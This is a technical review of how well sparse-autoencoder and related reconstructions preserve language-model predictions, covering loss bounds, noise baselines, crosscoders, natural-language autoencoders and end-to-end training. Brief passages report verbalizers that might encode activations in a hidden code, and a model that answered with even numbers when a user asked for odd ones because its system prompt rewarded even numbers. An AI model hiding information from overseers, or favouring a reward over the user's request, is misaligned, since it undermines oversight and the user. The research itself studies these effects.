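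The two figures are compatible because language models improve slowly as compute grows. A typical scaling law has the form

L(C) = E + A / Cᵃ

where C is the compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and a are fitted constants. If the loss rises from L to L', the equivalent fraction of compute is

C'/C = ((L − E) / (L' − E))^(1/a)

If L = 2.0, E = 1.5 and a = 0.05, raising L by 0.06 nats gives (0.50/0.56)²⁰, or 10 per cent, although the loss recovered from a zero baseline of 11 would be 99.3 per cent.

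The conversion depends on an accurate scaling curve, and small changes to the curve greatly change the result. With E = 1.7 instead of 1.5, the same increase corresponds to 2.6 per cent of the compute. Few researchers outside the large laboratories can fit such a curve for the model they study. A damaged model also isn't necessarily equivalent to a smaller one with the same loss, because the two may fail on different tokens. Even so, the measure shows that 98.2 per cent is further from perfect than it looks.

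### A bound on the original model's loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use substitution to derive what they call a certificate for an SAE in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. They measure the loss of the model with the reconstruction in place (the proxy), then ask whether this loss, with suitable corrections, gives a useful upper bound on the original model's loss over all text of the same kind.

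The proof needs a loss with a finite maximum, so they mix every predicted distribution half and half with a uniform one. For Llama-3-8B, the loss of any text then lies between 1 and about 18 bits per token, a range of Δ = 16.97 bits. (One bit is 0.693 nats.)

Next, they run the SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that becomes active. A restricted proxy may use only the features in this pool. With R for the average loss over all text of the same kind, the bound is

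R(original) ≤ R(restricted proxy) + ε + Δη

Here ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the unrestricted proxy, and η is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool. On any text, the original model's loss exceeds the unrestricted proxy's loss by at most the absolute difference between them, which averages to ε. The unrestricted and restricted proxies are identical unless the text needs a feature outside the pool, when they differ by at most Δ.

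For the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, which add up to 7.17. These estimates come from 10,000 sequences. Allowing for sampling error at 95 per cent confidence raises the bound to 7.92 bits. A bound is informative, or non-vacuous, if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the original model directly gives a much tighter bound, 5.50 bits, so bounding the loss through the SAE is useful only as a test of the SAE. The test is lenient, since with enough data and a complete pool, a reconstruction could add 5.8 bits to the loss and still pass. This figure takes into account that the original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits and that the bound counts the damage from the reconstruction twice, once in the proxy's loss and again in ε.

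The bound can also change with almost no change in the reconstruction. With an eighth of the calibration text, the pool missed a needed feature in 24.7 per cent of sequences instead of 0.3 per cent. The bound for layer 30 rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, although the proxy's loss and ε barely changed.

### Results by depth

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal inserted SAEs at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and measured accuracy on HellaSwag, which requires a model to choose the most plausible of four continuations. The original model scores 63.4 per cent.

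| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 58.2% |

Replacing layer 4 or layer 8 reduces the model's accuracy to chance, while replacing layer 30 preserves most of its accuracy but still changes a third of its top predictions. The certificate does not require close agreement with the original model. When layer 20 is replaced, the proxy matches the original on little more than a third of top tokens, yet its bound with unlimited data would be 12.5 bits, well below the uniform guess.

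### Separating local error from later growth

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a horizon-conditioned rollout to distinguish a poor reconstruction from an error that grows later. They run the original activation at layer ℓ and its reconstruction through the next k blocks, where k is the horizon, and compute the KL divergence between the resulting token distributions. A large divergence at k = 0 indicates a poor local reconstruction, while a divergence that starts small and rises with k indicates that the error grows in the later layers.

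At layers 4 and 8, the divergence was noticeable at the start and increased sharply within one or two blocks, eventually exceeding 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, it started lower but accumulated over longer horizons. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and stayed nearly flat. The late reconstructions were better to begin with, and their errors also grew less. A shorter path to the output was not their only advantage, because the divergences differed between layers even at the same short horizon.

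The separation is imperfect. An intermediate activation has no next-token probabilities of its own, so researchers usually obtain them by applying the model's output matrix early. An error can leave these probabilities unchanged at first, then change them when a later block uses the affected coordinate. This would show up as growth in the rollout even if the error vector never got longer. Growth in KL divergence also overstates growth in the error, because doubling a small error quadruples the divergence. Since each layer had its own SAE error, the rollout doesn't show how the layers would compare if their initial errors were the same size.

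The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested six layers from 0 to 10, and the bounds stayed close together. Inserting the SAE at layer 6 raised the loss by only about 0.2 bits, from 7.19 to 7.39. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal attribute the contrast to differences in how the models and SAEs were trained. The comparison can't isolate one cause, because the model, the type of SAE and the exact insertion point all differ.

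### Limits of the certificate

To compare models at equal sparsity, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 largest SAE features at every position. This may have caused part of the damage in Llama, whose SAEs are built to keep 192. The GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs use ReLU with a sparsity penalty and have no fixed number of active features.

Gao and colleagues found that keeping fewer features than in training gave a rougher but usable reconstruction in their own SAEs, whereas keeping far more made it substantially worse. Cutting 192 features to 64 should therefore lose information but leave the reconstruction usable. The amount lost can still matter. At layer 30, a stricter version of the certificate, which also covers every other pool of the same size, needed about 61,000 sequences to become informative with 32 features, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128.

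The KL divergence of 12.05 bits at layer 4 thus comes from an SAE with two-thirds of its usual features removed. Early layers may need more features than late ones, in which case the shared rule would exaggerate the effect of depth. A top-1 agreement of zero is also suspicious, since even a model that always predicted a comma would probably agree with the original sometimes. Running each SAE with its own rule would show how much of the pattern remains.

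The certificate also applies only to average loss. An average difference of 0.9 bits could mean a small difference on every text or a 9-bit difference on a tenth of them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the loss over each 32-token sequence before taking the absolute difference, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others within a sequence. At layer 30, this method gives an average difference of 0.92 bits per token, whereas the log-probability of each correct token changes by 1.40 bits on average. Mixing in the uniform distribution also accounts for some of this gap, because it limits the loss from any single very bad prediction.

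### What to report

The most useful baseline is a simpler approximation at the same layer that uses the same number of active components. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs that use 64 active features with two versions of principal component analysis, which describes activations by the directions in which they vary most. One version used a fixed set of 64 components, and the other chose 64 adaptively. The SAEs reconstructed the activations better than both. Inserting the baselines' reconstructions into the running model would test whether the SAEs' advantage extends to the output. Random noise with the same length as the reconstruction error is another common baseline, although researchers disagree about which noise is a fair comparison.

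Some controls are too weak to show whether a learned dictionary is good. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the values of the active features but assigned them to the wrong features, and the difference in loss rose substantially in all three models they tested. This shows that the number and size of active features are not all that matters. But the same change would probably raise the difference in loss for any learned dictionary, good or bad.

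An average should be reported with information about the tail. If 990 of 1,000 predictions have a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and the other ten have 5, the mean is 0.06, the same as if every prediction had a divergence of 0.06. The median and the 99th percentile distinguish the two cases. Looking at the tokens with the largest divergence also helps, because a reconstruction that fails only on negations or numbers may have an excellent average and be useless for explaining arithmetic.

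Good results on familiar text may not hold elsewhere. The bounds remained informative when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15 per cent of the tokens in their test text at random, but not on sequences made entirely of random tokens. Random tokens are an extreme test, and tests on other languages, computer code and long documents would be more relevant to most uses. Testing longer text is particularly important because Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used 32.

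Finally, the modified model should generate text with the reconstruction in place at every step, because measurements on fixed text can't show what happens after a wrong word. The position of the first differing token is easy to record, but different wording can still lead to the same result. The comparison therefore also needs a task with a checkable outcome, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. HellaSwag doesn't test generation, because the model only chooses between supplied continuations.

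## Do reconstructions used in interpretability preserve predictions?

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction usually changes a language model's predictions more than adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error. Gurnee (2024) reported this for GPT-2 Small. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed it in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, but also showed that much of the difference disappears when the noise resembles the variation among real activations.

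### Reconstruction errors and random noise

Gurnee used SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 32 features for every coordinate of the activation. For each activation h and its reconstruction h', he measured the length of the error, ε = ‖h' − h‖, and drew a random vector at the same distance from h. In separate runs, he replaced the activations at every position of one layer with the reconstructions and with the random vectors, then compared the KL divergences from the original predictions. He tested on about 2 million tokens in sequences of 128.

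Depending on the layer, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did. They also raised cross-entropy two to four times as much. The whole distribution of divergences shifted, so a few tokens with extreme divergences don't explain the higher mean. Shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to return vectors that are too short, doesn't explain it either.

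These ratios are large enough to matter but far below the worst case. Even at layer 11, the eigenvalues that Wang and colleagues measured in the same model imply a ratio of roughly 25 or more for the most sensitive direction. The SAE errors therefore tend to point in sensitive directions, but not close to the most sensitive one.

An SAE that repeats the same error at many positions could have produced the same result, because attention doesn't average out such errors. Gurnee checked this by replacing only the activation at token 32 in each of 16,000 texts. All the divergences fell, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as random noise at that token and the next. The only exception was at the next token when the replacement was made at layer 11. Correlation between errors at different positions is therefore not the main cause.

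Individual tokens also vary widely around the average. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction error with 500 random errors of the same length. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large excess over random error at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

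For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, probably because their errors point less towards the sensitive directions. The small size of one block's output relative to the residual stream doesn't explain the low ratio, because shrinking the reconstruction error and the random error equally leaves the ratio of their divergences unchanged, as long as the quadratic estimate holds.

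### Noise that resembles real activations

Gurnee's random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Most of the noise may therefore fall in directions that the network rarely uses. Gurnee recognized this problem, and Lee and Heimersheim built a baseline to address it. They drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, then scaled the difference between them to the length of the reconstruction error.

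If Σ is the covariance matrix and the unscaled differences have similar lengths, the quadratic estimate gives these average divergences:

- noise without a preferred direction: ½ε² tr(G)/d
- noise with the covariance of real activations: ½ε² tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ)

Random noise with no preferred direction and noise with the same covariance as the activations affect the output equally if activations vary equally in all directions. Their effects can differ a lot if activations vary most in the directions that most affect later layers. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates, ten of which hold 90 per cent of the variance, and the output responds equally to those ten and ignores the rest. The first kind of noise has 10 per cent of its squared length in those ten coordinates, and the second has 90 per cent. A reconstruction error of the same size with 30 per cent there is three times as harmful as the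 first kind of noise and a third as harmful as the second.

Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's comparison with this baseline. The average KL divergence was now generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal for SAEs with several numbers of active features. The agreement varied considerably at other layers, and they do not explain why. They also caution that they relied mainly on averages and that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

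They then stretched the reconstruction errors at layer 6 to lengths of up to 101. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart. For ordinary SAEs, the divergence stayed low at first (the activation plateau) and then rose roughly linearly, closely following the curve for the new baseline. The agreement at layer 6 therefore doesn't depend on one particular error length.

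Using a difference between two artificial activations matters because the older plateau experiments moved an activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction made the output change more, whether the target was real or artificial. When they left the original out of the direction, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones. This supports Heimersheim's doubt about the earlier finding that model outputs change more when an activation moves towards a real one.

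Gurnee's comparison shows that a network's tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to its tolerance of SAE errors. The newer comparison shows that an SAE error is about as harmful as a perturbation of the same length that follows the ordinary variation between activations. This makes it less likely that SAE training produces unusually destructive errors, but it doesn't lower the KL divergence. An approximation that kept what the downstream layers use and discarded the rest would do much less damage than the covariance baseline, but the SAEs at layer 6 did not.

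SAE errors resemble the new baseline more than random noise, plausibly because SAEs leave out whole features. For example, if an SAE has no direction for negation, its error lies along the model's negation direction, while random noise of the same length has only a tiny component in that direction. If activations are sums of feature directions, as many researchers assume, the difference between two activations also consists of features.

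### The linear part of the error

If a reconstruction h' omits a feature, so that it lacks the component of the activation h along some direction, the missing part, h − h', is a linear function of h. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a relationship by fitting a matrix B and a constant to predict h − h' from h. They called the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

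Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the linear prediction explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error, and less for SAEs with more features. Shrinkage accounted for only part of this predictability. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. If the prediction had captured only shrinkage, the similarity would have been close to 1.

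Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Gemma 2, SAEs with more features had less linear error, but at a fixed number of active features the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, so making SAEs bigger may never remove it. Choosing the active features with a slower search instead of the SAE's encoder lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

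Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error affects downstream layers by inserting reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back. Adding back either error reduced the cross-entropy roughly in proportion to that error's size, with perhaps a slightly larger reduction from the linear error. In one SAE they examined closely, the two errors were about equally large, so roughly half of the increase in cross-entropy would come from the nonlinear error, which doesn't shrink with more features.

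### When squared error tracks the output

Squared error can still be a good guide among similar SAEs. Gao and colleagues varied the number of features while holding the number of active ones fixed, and found a clean power law between squared error and KL divergence:

KL ≈ a · (squared error)ᵇ

where a and b are constants. The increase in cross-entropy followed a power law too. The quadratic estimate offers a partial explanation. If more features make the errors shorter without changing their mix of directions, KL divergence is proportional to squared error and b is 1. Another exponent would mean that the mix changes with size, or that the errors are too long for the estimate.

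A researcher can rank SAEs within such a family by squared error without running the language model. Comparing different kinds of SAE this way is riskier, because the constants can change. With 128 active features and the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised GPT-2 Small's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. So a TopK SAE could have a larger squared error than another kind of SAE and still preserve the predictions better.

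The law also fails when the number of active features changes after training. When Gao and colleagues kept many more features active than during training, the loss worsened less than the squared error did. The extra features presumably add error mostly in directions that have little effect on the downstream layers.

The effect of reconstruction error on the loss also depends on where the SAE is placed. Lieberum and colleagues found that similar unexplained variance raises the loss more in the residual stream than in one block's output. If an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, an error of 30 per cent in that output is an error of only 3 per cent in the stream. They point out that the same asymmetry appears without an SAE, since replacing the residual stream with its mean raises the loss far more than replacing one block's output with its mean. An FVE of 0.9 for an MLP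 is therefore weaker evidence of a good approximation than it looks, because even a bad approximation there may raise the loss only slightly.

### Reconstructions that improve the score

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between reconstruction error and behaviour in an experiment on tool use. They studied the language model Qwen2.5-3B and a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. They used crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that encode the activations of two models together and reconstruct both from one shared set of active features.

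Researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different settings, including the total number of features (8,192 or 16,384) and the number of active features (45, 90 or 160). In 36 of the crosscoders, some features could serve only one of the two models. The researchers inserted the reconstructions into the models, gave each model 100 prompts that it had not seen in training, and counted how often it named a suitable tool.

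| Model | Original activations | Reconstructions, average of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for tool use | 19% | 50.1% |
| Base model | 0% | 6.8% |

All 48 crosscoders improved the trained model's score, by 7 to 64 percentage points. The correlation between training error and improvement was 0.08 (95 per cent interval −0.21 to 0.36). Even at the top of that interval, training error would account for only 13 per cent of the variation in improvement.

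These reconstructions did not preserve the model's behaviour. Faithful reconstructions would have left accuracy near 19 per cent, but it rose by 31 points. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the sparse bottleneck removes irrelevant parts of the activation and keeps those that matter for tool calls. Another possible explanation is that the crosscoders pulled uncertain activations towards a typical tool call, because half of their training examples came from tool use.

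There are other reasons to be cautious about the low correlation. The training error is an average over both models and over general text as well as tool examples, so it doesn't directly measure how well a crosscoder rebuilds the trained model's activations on the test prompts. The 48 errors were also fairly similar, with a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation between 0.007 and 0.010 in each group. A sample that included some very bad crosscoders might show a clearer relationship. The experiment also covered only one pair of models and one task. Still, among these reasonably good crosscoders, a slightly lower training error did not help predict how much this behaviour would change.

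### Combining the effects of features

Interpretability researchers often use a reconstruction to explain an output by listing the active features and the effect of each one. This works best if the effects are additive. An SAE's decoder adds the features' directions, but later layers may not respond to them additively.

For example, suppose that two features each have strength 1 and the downstream layers compute max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the features' strengths. Removing a feature sets its strength to 0, so removing either feature or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Adding the two separate effects would predict a drop of 2 from removing both. This mismatch occurs even if the SAE's reconstruction is perfect.

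Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this matters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed different combinations of them from the activation and recorded the effect on a chosen behaviour. They fitted an additive model to 256 combinations and tested it on 128 others. The first-order SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR₁, is the fraction of the variation that the best additive model does not explain. In the two-feature example, SAR₁ is one third if all four combinations are equally likely.

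The residual was small in many of the 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour tested. In the 18 main ones, the additive model's ranking of feature combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and adding terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. The SAE features did better than rotated versions of the same directions in all 18. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median SAR₁ was 0.02 for the SAE features and 0.12 after rotation. So SAE features give a simpler account of their joint effect than arbitrary coordinates.

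The features' effects were much less additive when researchers used them as steering directions, adding them to an activation to change the model's behaviour. With 16 steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, an additive model left an estimated 64 per cent of the variation in the response to the MMLU-Pro benchmark unexplained. Including pairs of directions reduced this to 39 per cent.

Ma and colleagues then compared six SAEs at the same site in Gemma-3 1B to see whether poor reconstruction goes with poor predictions from the additive model. They measured how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction of change for a combination. They also measured selection regret, the loss from choosing the combination that the additive model ranks highest instead of the best one. The table gives rank correlations across prompts.

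| Behaviour | Unexplained variance and wrong direction | SAR₁ and wrong direction | Unexplained variance and regret | SAR₁ and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Picking the right name | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Poor reconstruction had almost no relationship with either kind of mistake. This is less surprising given that Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so the model received exactly its original activation when all 16 features were present. The test therefore can't show whether a reconstruction preserves predictions. It does show that a researcher can have an SAE with excellent FVE and still make mistakes when combining its features, because FVE doesn't measure how the downstream layers respond to several changes at once.

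### Rebuilding an activation from a description

SAE features come without names, so researchers must work out an explanation of what each one represents. Gao and colleagues tested how much of a model's behaviour such explanations can capture. They described features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with simple token patterns, predicted the features' strengths from those patterns alone, and inserted the resulting reconstruction into the model. The explanations captured more of the model's behaviour than a description based on pairs of adjacent tokens would.

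Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has since trained models to rebuild activations directly from ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The activation reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the description and returns a vector. Training minimizes the average of

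‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the description and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor computes from it. The activations all have length 1 after rescaling, so the method represents their direction but not their original length.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words. It samples descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error. A penalty keeps its word probabilities close to those of its starting version. Before this stage, both copies are trained on text summaries written by another Claude model, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

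A few paragraphs can determine much of a vector with thousands of coordinates, but the reconstruction is rough. With an FVE of 0.6, the typical error is 63 per cent as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean. With an FVE of 0.8, it is 45 per cent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations became more informative during training. They used tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the text. Scores rose with FVE for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. FVE was less useful for comparing models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tasks. Differences between the models make this result hard to interpret.

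### Identifying a state without describing it

A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that the text describes it truthfully. Suppose a model had only 1,000 possible activations and the verbalizer gave each one a number. "State 437" would then allow a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note the same problem for SAEs. An SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature, which would eliminate reconstruction error without producing any useful structure.

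This is a practical risk. In early runs without the practice on summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only a little, so most of the information must be in the text's meaning, not its exact wording.

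The explanations can be readable but false, and they often include invented details about the input. In one explanation, the verbalizer wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. Such a mistake may even help the reconstruction. If the verbalizer regularly names that chronicle when the subject is Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the name.

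Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false claims related to the subject, then unrelated ones. Individual cases were too noisy for the method to show whether a particular claim was true. During training, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) improved while the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

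General claims about the subject were more often correct than specific ones, and so were claims that appeared at several nearby tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the explanations for recurring themes. The evidence for this approach comes from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way, and they may have a different error rate.

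To test claims of that kind, the researchers edited explanations and looked for a matching change in behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, took the difference Δ between the two vectors and added it to the original activation:

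h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, that it may matter more at another layer, or that the reconstruction may not preserve it well.

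The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model read a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and when a user then asked for a random odd number, it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token of the system prompt and added the resulting vector there. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and all of its answers were still numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using, because the edit changed the reward it described and not the requested answer.

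A random vector had less effect in the same test, but that is a weak control. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions without the covariance of real activations tend to change the output less anyway. A stricter control would use the difference between reconstructions of two unrelated explanations.

Neither steering test shows that the reconstruction itself preserves predictions, because both tests add a difference, Δ, to the original activation instead of replacing it with the reconstruction. If the reconstructor makes the same error on the original and edited explanations, the error cancels in Δ. Steering can therefore work even when inserting the reconstruction would badly damage the output.

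Evidence from outside the model can sometimes check an explanation. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the explanations referred to that language well before the answer began, as if the model took the user for a native speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with answers left in the original language, which confirmed that the explanations had pointed to a real cause.

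## Training a reconstruction on the output instead of the activation

Squared error weights every direction of an activation equally, although some directions affect the later layers more than others. The obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Liao and colleagues did something similar for image denoisers in 2018 by comparing later representations instead of pixels.

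### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the reconstruction into the language model at every training step and run the remaining layers on it. The loss is

L = KL + φ‖z‖₁

where KL is the divergence between the original and the new predictions, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' strengths, and φ sets how strongly the loss favours sparsity. Gradients flow back through the later layers, but only the SAE's weights change.

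This loss doesn't compare h' with h, so the SAE can match the output with a reconstruction that differs from the original activation. Suppose the later layers compute a logit as h₁ + h₂, and on a certain kind of text the activation is always (2, 0). A reconstruction of (0, 2) gives the same logit and a KL divergence of zero. A researcher who read the SAE's features would conclude that the second coordinate holds the information, although deleting that coordinate from the original activation would change nothing.

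Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained a second kind of SAE, whose loss has an extra term:

L = KL + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − ℓ) · Σₖ ‖h'ₖ − hₖ‖²

In the last term, L is the number of layers, ℓ is the layer with the SAE, and the sum runs over the layers after ℓ. The vectors hₖ and h'ₖ are the activations at layer k in the original and modified runs. The sum leaves out layer ℓ itself, but the residual connection carries an error there forward unless a later block cancels it. In a residual stream, the swap from (2, 0) to (0, 2) would therefore usually change the activations at the next layer and raise the loss.

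They compared the three kinds of SAE in the middle of GPT-2 Small, choosing SAEs that did similar damage to the predictions:

| Trained on | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal sparsity, the increase in cross-entropy from each end-to-end SAE was less than 45 per cent of the increase from the ordinary SAE. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably improve the ordinary SAE.

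The worry about different routes was partly justified. With the KL loss alone, the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. Two SAEs trained on KL from different random starts also learned quite different features, so many sets of features can produce nearly the same output. Adding the term for later activations largely removed both problems. The errors in the later layers became almost as small as the ordinary SAE's, and different random starts produced similar features.

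A large error in the later layers doesn't prove that the modified run computed its output differently, though. The SAE may have left out content that the network never uses, and the resulting error then persists in the residual stream. A more direct test would be to delete the same attention head in the original and modified runs and compare the effects on the output.

With the extra term, the SAE needed about a third more active features than with KL alone, although it also did slightly less damage. Braun and colleagues note that the term may encourage features with little effect on the output, because it again uses squared error, but at later layers. Both end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs.

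### A short fine-tune

The extra compute can be much greater when a researcher trains many SAEs. In ordinary training, the researcher can stop the language model at the chosen layer, store the activations, shuffle them, and reuse them for every SAE. End-to-end training needs full runs of the model with and without the reconstruction, plus a backward pass. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training can multiply the compute for collecting activations by up to 48.

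His alternative is to train on squared error almost to the end and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½(‖h' − h‖² + α · KL)

He resets α for each batch so that the two terms are equally large. Before this scaling, their sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. The fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 per cent of the rise in cross-entropy.

On Gemma-2-2B, it did as well as or better than using both terms throughout 500 million tokens of training when the SAE had 40, 80 or 160 active features, and took about half the time. With 20 active features it did worse and had not fully converged. (This end-to-end baseline includes squared error at the SAE's own layer, so it matches neither of Braun and colleagues' losses exactly.)

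A very simple correction, changing the SAE's weights by matrices of rank 2, achieved more than half of the gain. Karvonen also compared the fine-tune with the approach of *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which keeps the SAE fixed and adjusts the language model around it. The fine-tune did slightly better. It also leaves the language model unchanged, which is important if the aim is to explain that model.

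Combining the corrections added little, which suggests that they all fix the same part of the error. A better output after fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has found many new features.

Karvonen's results are also relevant to the objection about different routes. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same loss on held-out text as fine-tuning on both KL and squared error, but the activation error was much larger. Including some squared error in the training objective therefore keeps the reconstruction near the original activation and has little effect on held-out loss.

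It is less clear whether the features become more useful. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE features, the fine-tune helped ReLU SAEs isolate known concepts but made them worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout scored notably lower on several tests than other SAEs with similar cross-entropy. One possible reason is that end-to-end training can't shuffle activations from different texts. Karvonen also suggests that these SAEs may be more faithful to the network but harder to interpret, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations.

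### Weighting the error by gradients

A cheaper way to account for the later layers is to weight the error by their sensitivity, as in the estimate ½eᵀGe. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, give a form of this estimate that doesn't require the matrix G:

KL ≈ ½ · average of (e · ξ)²

Here ξ is the gradient, with respect to the activation, of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. In the earlier two-coordinate example, an error of −0.3 in the first coordinate gives ½(e · ξ)² = 0.08 for class 1 and 0.60 for class 2. Their average, weighted by the class probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, is 0.22, as before.

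Since ξ depends only on the original activation, a researcher could compute it once, store it with the activation, and still shuffle the data. Training code already computes the gradient for the token that actually came next, so a researcher could use that token instead of a sampled one. The average would then be correct if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, but it may be wrong otherwise.

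This kind of loss also relies on a local estimate, which holds only for small errors. It does not penalize errors in directions where the gradient is zero, so these errors could grow until the estimate no longer holds. Adding a squared-error term would limit their growth.

### Preserving readouts

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs change the weighting without using the later layers at all. His training method takes a group of activations and their reconstructions, draws random targets, and measures how much the reconstructions distort the readouts for those targets. The loss is

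L = α · (relative squared error) + γ · R + sparsity term

where R is this distortion divided by the squared size of the original readouts' predictions. The squared error has to stay in the loss because R doesn't change if the SAE rotates every activation in the same way.

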